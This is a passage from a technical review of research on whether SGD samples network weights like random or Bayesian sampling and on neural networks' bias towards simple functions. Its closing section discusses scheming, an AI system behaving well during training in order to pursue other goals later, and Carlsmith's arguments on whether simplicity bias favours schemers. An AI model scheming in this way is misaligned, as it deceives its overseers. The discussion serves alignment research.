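In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko replaced guess and check with a counting method that works with larger training sets. They restricted every weight to −1 or +1, so a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings. They estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

Their method, the Wang-Landau algorithm, comes from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the weight settings and starts with the same estimate of g for every pair of accuracies. Each step proposes flipping a few weights, usually between three and nine. If the flip would change the accuracies from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′), the walk accepts it with probability

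min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)),

using the current estimates. It then multiplies the estimate for wherever it now stands by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718. Pairs that the walk visits often become harder to enter, and this pushes it towards rare ones, including perfect training accuracy. When it has visited all pairs about equally often, the algorithm replaces f by its square root and starts a new count of visits. It stops when f is very close to 1.

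The estimates end up proportional to the true counts. A walk with these acceptance probabilities spends time at each pair in proportion to the true count divided by the estimate, so if it spends equal time at every pair, that ratio must be the same for all of them.

The number of weight settings with perfect training accuracy peaks sharply at one test accuracy, so a random sample from these settings would almost always have a test accuracy close to that peak. Pakman and colleagues compared the peak with the test accuracy of networks trained with Adam and BinaryConnect, a gradient method for binary weights. The table gives test accuracies for their base network, which has 75,958 weights, on all ten MNIST digits.

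| Training images | Random sampling | Training with small batches | Training with the full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

The gap between random sampling and small-batch training fell from 27.4 points to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper and a wider network, and repeated all three tests on Fashion-MNIST. In all six cases the gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30. But in three of them it rose slightly from 300 to 600 images, and at 600 it still ranged from 6.7 to 11.7 points.

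A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink when both methods make fewer errors. In the table, random sampling makes 1.6 times as many errors as small-batch training with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600. Compared with full-batch training, the ratio rises from 1.7 to 2.2. The evidence that the methods converge therefore depends on whether random sampling is compared with small-batch or full-batch training. Networks with continuous weights may also behave differently.

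Volume measurements suggest why more data helps random sampling. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, then measured how far they could move the weights in random directions before the training loss passed a threshold. Weights learned from a large training set also fit a small part of it, but the low-loss region around them is much smaller than the region around weights learned from the small part alone. Adding data shrinks both regions, but the one that generalises poorly shrinks faster, so the other becomes relatively large. This method misses any part of a region that a straight line from the trained weights cannot reach. The pattern also did not hold on two other tasks, a two-dimensional spiral and modular arithmetic.

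### Experiments where random sampling does better

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, report results much more favourable to the volume hypothesis. (Entropy here is the logarithm of the volume of weight space.) They used versions of the Wang-Landau algorithm for continuous weights to compare typical weight settings with SGD at the same training loss. Typical settings did much better than SGD in all eight experiments on a toy problem of separating two spirals. They also predicted house prices more accurately, generally did better on MNIST with 250 training images, and had a strong advantage in a ten-layer residual network trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. In a test that retrained only the last part of a language model to predict a property of polymers, typical settings were slightly better than SGD or about equal.

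Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict with Peleg and Hein to the amount of data, since Yang and colleagues generally used more. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues found an advantage for typical settings with 250 MNIST images, while with 300 images the binary networks trained with small batches beat random sampling by 6.5 to 14.9 points. But Yang and colleagues used a very different network, with only 362 weights, about 200 times fewer than the smallest binary network.

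Yang and colleagues also varied the network's width. On a regression version of the spiral problem with 250 training points, the advantage of typical settings shrank as they widened the network from 30 units per layer, and it disappeared at 1,000. They used Adam for this comparison because SGD did much worse. Narrower networks showed a larger advantage on the other tasks too. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps SGD more than it helps random sampling, and suggests that the advantage depends on both data and network size.

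### What distribution does SGD sample from?

These experiments measure how well SGD's solutions predict, but they do not give a formula for how often SGD reaches each one. The simplest candidate is the Bayesian posterior over weights, with the total training loss treated as a negative log-likelihood. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose say that real training probably does not sample from this posterior. Even if SGD runs long enough to reach a steady state, its distribution within a single valley of the loss differs from the posterior when the valley is steeper in some directions than in others.

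Scherlis and Belrose defend the weaker claim that the Bayesian proportions hold only between basins of attraction. The probability that training ends in a low-loss region is then proportional to the prior probability of that region's basin. For gradient descent without noise, this is true almost by definition, because a run stays in the basin where it starts. Whether large basins contain large volumes of low-loss weights is a harder question, which the 2021 paper also left open.

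Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume around a trained network from how far its weights can move in many directions before its outputs change by more than a set amount. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the chance of drawing an equivalent network from the initial distribution at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Random sampling is hopeless at this scale, but volumes can still be compared between networks. They found smaller volumes around networks that had overfitted and generalised badly. A volume-based account predicts this, but the result does not show that SGD reaches regions in proportion to their volume.

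Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, derive a different approximation, a tempered posterior. Tempering means raising the likelihood to a power β before combining it with the prior:

p_β(θ|S) ∝ p(θ) × p(S|θ)^β.

Here p(θ) is the prior density of the weights θ, and p(S|θ) is the likelihood. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and increasing β gives the data more weight relative to the prior.

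Hennick and De Baerdemacker model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. If the process reaches a steady state within a region of weight space, and a constant multiplying the loss is set to 1, its density there is proportional to exp(−ℓ(θ)/D), where ℓ is the average loss over m training examples and D is the rate of diffusion in that region. The likelihood is exp(−mℓ(θ)), so this density is the likelihood raised to the power β = 1/(mD). D depends on the volume of nearby low-loss weights and on how quickly SGD spreads through it. SGD cannot easily reach some regions, so it concentrates more heavily than the posterior in others.

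The derivation assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and it does not cover Adam. In a test on toy data, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many small networks and compared how SGD and an approximate Bayesian sampler distributed their solutions among clusters. The two distributions differed at first but matched closely after tempering. However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the scale that sets D by finding the value that best fitted SGD's observed distribution, so the match is weak evidence.

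They present the result as an explanation of the 2021 findings, but the connection is weak. Mingard and colleagues stopped training long before one would expect it to reach a steady state. They also used a 0-1 likelihood in their cross-entropy comparisons, which tempering does not change because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to a positive power.

The steady-state density also contains no term for the distribution of the initial weights, but the simplicity-prior account depends on that distribution. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much the initial weights still matter after training. They multiplied the initial weights of residual networks by different constants and trained the networks on CIFAR-10. With a low learning rate and batches of 128, SGD fitted at least 99.5% of the training labels at every scale, but test accuracy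 fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed this spread. With Adam, the spread was only 4.3 points. Well-tuned SGD, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, removed the spread and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

Das and colleagues conclude that the bias of a trained network is the architecture's prior after training has filtered it. Their experiment shows that training has a strong effect, but the experiment hardly varies the prior over functions. The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying the initial weights by a constant should barely change the labels that a random network gives. Guess and check would then perform about equally well at every scale, as it did for Peleg and Hein. The 26-point spread comes mainly from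 how SGD moves, and removing that spread does not show that training has erased a preference for simple functions.

### Do the later results contradict the 2021 paper?

These tests do not contradict the measurements in "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?", which came mostly from networks trained on 10,000 images. Sixteen images of two digits leave many functions with similar posterior probability, and the explanation offered by Mingard and colleagues predicts a poor match in that case. The downward trend found by Pakman and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, though it was measured only up to 600 images. The CIFAR-10 result of Yang and colleagues extends the evidence to 2,500 images, but for a narrower comparison at equal training loss.

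The large width of the 2021 networks does not resolve the conflict. Peleg and Hein argue that the infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks, but in their experiments guess and check performed much the same at every width. The approximation may therefore describe random sampling fairly well in networks of ordinary size. Their SGD result is harder to reconcile with the 2021 claim, because networks trained with SGD differed more from random sampling as width increased. If SGD and the posterior agree in wide networks trained on 10,000 images, the amount of data and the easy tasks are more likely to be the reasons than the width.

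Part of the difference arises because Mingard and colleagues stopped training early, whereas Peleg and Hein trained for 60 epochs. After a single epoch, Peleg and Hein's SGD networks had normalised losses similar to those of networks found by guess and check, but they still predicted better at equal loss. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, longer training brought Adam closer to the posterior. Their posterior, based on 10,000 images, was accurate enough for further training to move towards it, while with Peleg and Hein's 16 images SGD could improve well beyond the posterior.

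The later results contradict the broader claim that the optimiser's contribution is always secondary. The share of SGD's above-chance accuracy that random sampling also achieves gives a rough idea of how much the optimiser contributes. For Peleg and Hein's 16 images, the share is 71% with standard initialisation. For the base binary network on MNIST, it is 91% with 600 images but only 40% with 30, so with 30 images most of the improvement over chance depends on gradient training.

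## Does a bias towards simple functions explain good predictions?

Even if random weights are biased towards simple functions and SGD preserves that bias, a network will predict well only if a simple function describes the data. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen inputs across all the target functions that agree with its training labels. On each unseen input, half of these functions give the label 0 and half give 1, so any prediction is right for half of them. A bias towards simple functions can therefore raise accuracy on some targets only by lowering it on others.

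The loss on any one of those other targets can be tiny, because there are so many of them. Fewer than 2^41 of the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs have a program of 40 bits or less. A learner can predict these functions very well and still be almost exactly at chance on the average complicated function. The third premise, that the problems people give to networks mostly have simple solutions, is therefore a claim about the world.

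When a problem does have a simple solution, there is a standard argument that a simple function which fits the data will also predict well. Few functions are simple, so it is unlikely that one of them fits many examples by luck. Suppose a learner picks a function from a set H that fits m random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is then at most

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 18% if H contains the roughly 2^21 functions of complexity 20 or less. If H includes all functions up to complexity 70, the bound is 52%, which is useless. A network can express nearly all 2^128 functions, so the argument applies to networks only if their preference for simple functions is strong enough to replace a strict limit on complexity.

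### Weakening the bias on purpose

To show that this preference makes networks generalise, one has to change it and check whether generalisation changes too. That is difficult with ReLU networks, because their prior hardly depends on the scale of the random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, instead used tanh units, which map their input to a value between −1 and 1. When the weights of a deep tanh network are small, the network is in an ordered regime, where differences between two inputs tend to shrink from layer to layer. Large weights put it in a chaotic regime, where small differences grow, similar inputs can get unrelated labels, and the simplicity bias is weaker.

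Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and seven binary inputs. They drew the initial weights from a Gaussian and raised its standard deviation, σ, from 1 to 8. For each target function, they trained networks from 1,000 random starting points until the networks fitted 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested them on the other 64.

On simple targets, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ = 8. The σ = 1 networks usually found functions simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks found more complicated ones. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complicated, and both groups did badly on very complicated ones. A learner that chose uniformly among the fitting functions performed at chance level on all targets.

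Mingard and colleagues also discarded every function above a chosen complexity. The uniform learner's error grew in proportion to this limit, as the bound above suggests. For the networks with σ = 1, the error hardly changed once the limit was high enough to include the target, because those networks rarely produced very complex functions.

### A strong preference that is still too weak

The networks with σ = 8 are biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39), so each of the simplest functions still has a probability of only about 3 × 10^(−14). By comparison, the most common function in the ReLU network of Valle Pérez and colleagues had a probability of around 1%.

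The effect of the preference depends on how it compares with the number of functions at each complexity K, which grows roughly as 2^K. The prior over complexity, P(K), is the total probability of all functions with complexity K. If each function has probability proportional to 2^(−K), this cancels the growth in their number and P(K) is flat. Measurements for σ = 1 were close to flat. For σ = 8, P(f) falls too slowly with K to cancel the growth, so nearly all the probability goes to complex functions.

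The table gives a rough calculation of how sensitive the result is to the slope, comparing a prior proportional to 2^(−K) with one proportional to 2^(−K/2). The last two rows show what remains after training on 64 examples. A random function fits all 64 labels with probability 2^(−64), and the target always fits them.

| Relative weight | Prior 2^(−K) | Prior 2^(−K/2) |
|---|---|---|
| All functions of complexity 20 | 1 | 2^10 |
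| All functions of complexity 100 | 1 | 2^50 |
| A target of complexity 20, after training | 2^(−20) | 2^(−10) |
| Functions of complexity 128 that fit by luck | 2^(−64) | 1 |

With the steeper prior, both levels have equal weight before training. With the shallower one, level 100 has 2^40, or about 10^12, times the weight of level 20. The training data do not make up for this. Under the shallower prior, the lucky functions outweigh the target by a factor of about 1,000. Under the steeper prior, the target outweighs them by about 10^13. (The calculation leaves out functions of intermediate complexity and those that nearly match the target.)

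This is why Mingard and colleagues say that the bias must be strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions. A steeper prior than 2^(−K) could cause the opposite problem, because the network would rarely find complicated functions even when they were needed to fit the data. Mingard and colleagues did not test this because they could not make the bias much stronger.

### Predicting what SGD finds

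If this explanation is right, the prior and the data together should predict the complexity of the functions that SGD finds. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, that is 0.6 for a function with one error in 128 and about 10^(−8) for a function with 32. Mingard and colleagues combine this with the prior over complexity:

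P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε)^m⟩.

The angle brackets stand for an average over the five functions of complexity K with the lowest errors. The first factor comes from untrained networks and the second from the target function, so the prediction doesn't use SGD. The formula reproduced the main features of what SGD found for three targets and several training set sizes, with both σ = 1 and σ = 8.

The formula is crude because it multiplies the probability of a whole level by the fit of that level's five best functions, although most functions at that level fit much worse. Mingard and colleagues assume that the result is proportional to the true posterior, and they report that using one function or 50 instead of five makes little difference.

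Even so, the formula's success with both networks suggests that training is not the main cause of the poor generalisation at σ = 8. Large initial weights do change how a tanh network trains, because they push the units towards the flat ends of the curve, where gradients are small. But the formula leaves training out, so it should not work for both networks if training were the main cause.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

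The evidence from images is less complete. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose as they increased σ or added layers, both of which make the network more chaotic. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes run through the data. Raising σ from 1 to 2 in a ten-layer network made random functions much more complex by this measure.

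They also gave wrong labels to 25% or 50% of the MNIST training images. The less chaotic networks lost much of their advantage, as they had with complicated Boolean targets. However, the networks were too large for them to calculate the second factor in the formula, so they had no prediction to compare with SGD. The objection about training therefore remains open for images, especially since experiments by Das and colleagues point to a large effect of this kind.

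The account's third premise is that real problems are simple enough for a bias towards simple functions to help. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are relatively simple, and argue that we can learn something about the structure of nature from the success of networks across the sciences. That inference is reasonable if one already accepts the account, but using it as evidence for the third premise would be circular. The experiment with wrong labels is better evidence, because random labels certainly make the target more complex. It shows that the advantage depends on structure in the data, but not that this structure is simplicity in Kolmogorov's sense.

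The study is also limited to the question of why networks generalise at all. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the optimiser adds.

### When the simple function is the wrong one

So far, the test data have come from the same source as the training data. A simple function can predict well on such data and still fail on data from a different source. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise water birds by the water behind them, and then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

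Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, analyse when this happens. They treat learning as compression, where a learner chooses the model p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. With little data, L(p) dominates, so the learner chooses a simple shortcut. If a reliable model needs 1,000 more bits than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per label, the learner switches to it after 10,000 examples.

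More data can also make predictions worse in new conditions. A still more complicated model may exploit details of the places where the data were collected, and with enough examples the learner will pick up these details too. The learner relies on the features that carry over to new conditions only in a middle range of N. Marty and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with an added colour and a small watermark, both of which gave clues to the label. They report that networks moved from one kind of feature to the next in the order the theory predicts. A bias towards simplicity therefore encourages the shortcut when data are scarce and protects against the watermark in the middle range.

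Image models based on CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, show a different trade-off. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the bias by smoothing the units of some networks and rescaling the layers of others. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from new sources after fine-tuning, but were less robust to adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to fool the model. They call a model simple if it responds mainly to gradual changes across an image rather than to fine detail, which is very different from being computable by a short program.

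### Simple by what measure?

The choice of measure matters because a prior of 2^(−K) turns small differences in complexity into large differences in probability. Kolmogorov complexity varies between programming languages by a constant, which is negligible for very long strings. But the Boolean functions in these experiments are only 128 bits long, and a shift of ten bits changes 2^(−K) by a factor of about 1,000. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) also worries that it is often unclear when such constants matter in arguments from simplicity.

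The computable measures of complexity that researchers use instead often agree, which suggests that the bias doesn't depend on which measure they choose. But each detects only certain kinds of regularity. Chang and colleagues point out that some measures of sensitivity cannot distinguish a complicated model from a simple one with large outputs.

Mingard has conceded much of this. In an online discussion, *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a reader objected that networks favour functions that can be compressed in certain ways, whereas Kolmogorov complexity allows any computable method of compression. Mingard agreed that "Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure of complexity here" and explained that the term came from the theorem behind the upper bound on P(f). He also agreed that some simple functions occupy only a small share of weight space.

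His example is the identity function, which copies a string of bits from input to output. He credits the example to Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2021 paper. A very short program can compute this function, yet fully connected networks learn it badly. If the training examples are all odd numbers in binary, the network doesn't reliably copy even numbers.

Skalse has suggested that fully connected networks favour functions with small Boolean circuits, or something close to that. A circuit is built from logic gates and cannot reuse a gate in a loop, so some functions with short programs need very large circuits. Circuit size is a more plausible measure than program length for a network that passes its input through each layer once. But it cannot fully explain which functions networks favour, because copying bits needs no gates. Parity is also an exception, since it needs a number of gates roughly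 proportional to the number of inputs, yet De Palma and colleagues concluded that wide random networks almost never compute it.

One could avoid such exceptions by calling a function simple whenever networks tend to learn it. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity", because the claim that networks tend to learn simple functions would then be true by definition. The account explains generalisation only if someone can measure simplicity without looking at which functions networks tend to learn.

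### Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory

Skalse makes a related demand of a rival theory, singular learning theory (SLT), which is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. One of its central quantities, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), measures roughly how many parameters matter near a given setting. A low RLCT means the parameters can move in many directions without changing the function. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on settings that fit well and have a low RLCT, and some writers say this is why networks generalise.

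In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) objects that a low RLCT need not mean a simple function. The functions a Bayesian learner favours depend on its prior over parameters and its parameter-function map, and SLT's general theorems provide little information about either. Skalse gives the example of a model that uses 15 parameters to fit polynomials of up to the fourth degree. The theory applies to this model, but Skalse argues that the model would favour a complicated polynomial over a simpler one that fits equally well. It would still learn the right answer with unlimited data, but classical theory already explains that case.

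Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on SLT, was not sure that this example had the claimed property, but accepted that some models do. He thinks the RLCT measures how hard a function is to represent in a given model, so there is no reason it should match Kolmogorov complexity. He also thinks SLT comes close to explaining how overparameterised models can generalise at all, but it has not explained why neural networks do so on real data. Skalse said this was exactly the criticism.

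In another reply, Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, noted that the explanation Skalse prefers is itself a study of singular models, so it could count as part of SLT. The two approaches are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about which part of the problem matters most. Separately, Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that SLT's approximations can be very inaccurate for large networks with finite data.

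The simplicity-prior account deals with the parameter-function map, but it only partly meets Skalse's demand. Skalse acknowledges that the account does not identify which measure of complexity describes networks' bias towards simple functions. Without that measure, it is hard to predict which of two fairly simple functions a network will learn.

### Reception in AI alignment

Skalse introduced the work in a post on the Alignment Forum to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Skalse argued that they need to know how networks will behave in new situations, which depends on inductive bias. Several readers found the comparison between SGD and random sampling more convincing than the arguments about Kolmogorov complexity. One objected that writing a function as a string of bits discards the distances between inputs, which matter for data such as images.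 The reply was that many measures of complexity give similar results, so the ideal one probably would too. The reader answered that this need not hold once the distances are discarded.

The work also appears in the debate about scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. According to one argument, training is more likely to produce a schemer because many goals would lead a system to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well for the right reasons. If SGD resembles random sampling, this count is of little use by itself, because the probability of each kind of system depends on how much of weight space it occupies. The same kind of count would wrongly predict that trained networks do no better than chance.

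Carlsmith cites the 2021 paper and Mingard's later summary as possible evidence that SGD favours simple functions, though he says he hasn't examined them in depth. He then considers whether such a bias would favour schemers, since many goals can motivate scheming and SGD could lead to the simplest of them. He suspects the advantage is tiny, because a capable system must represent concepts such as honesty anyway and only needs to specify which one it pursues. If it has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits can specify any of them. At one parameter per bit, those 50 bits would take up one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

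Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why SGD favours simplicity. If simple goals help because they free parameters for other uses, 50 bits matters only as a share of the model's capacity, and that share is negligible. But under a prior of 2^(−K), the absolute number of bits matters, and 50 extra bits make a function about 10^15 times less likely. Carlsmith notes that if SGD selected very strongly for simplicity, we should also expect goals unrelated to training, such as maximising the amount of hydrogen, and he doubts that this would happen.

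The experiments cannot settle the matter, because nobody has measured how much of a language model's weight space corresponds to one goal rather than another.
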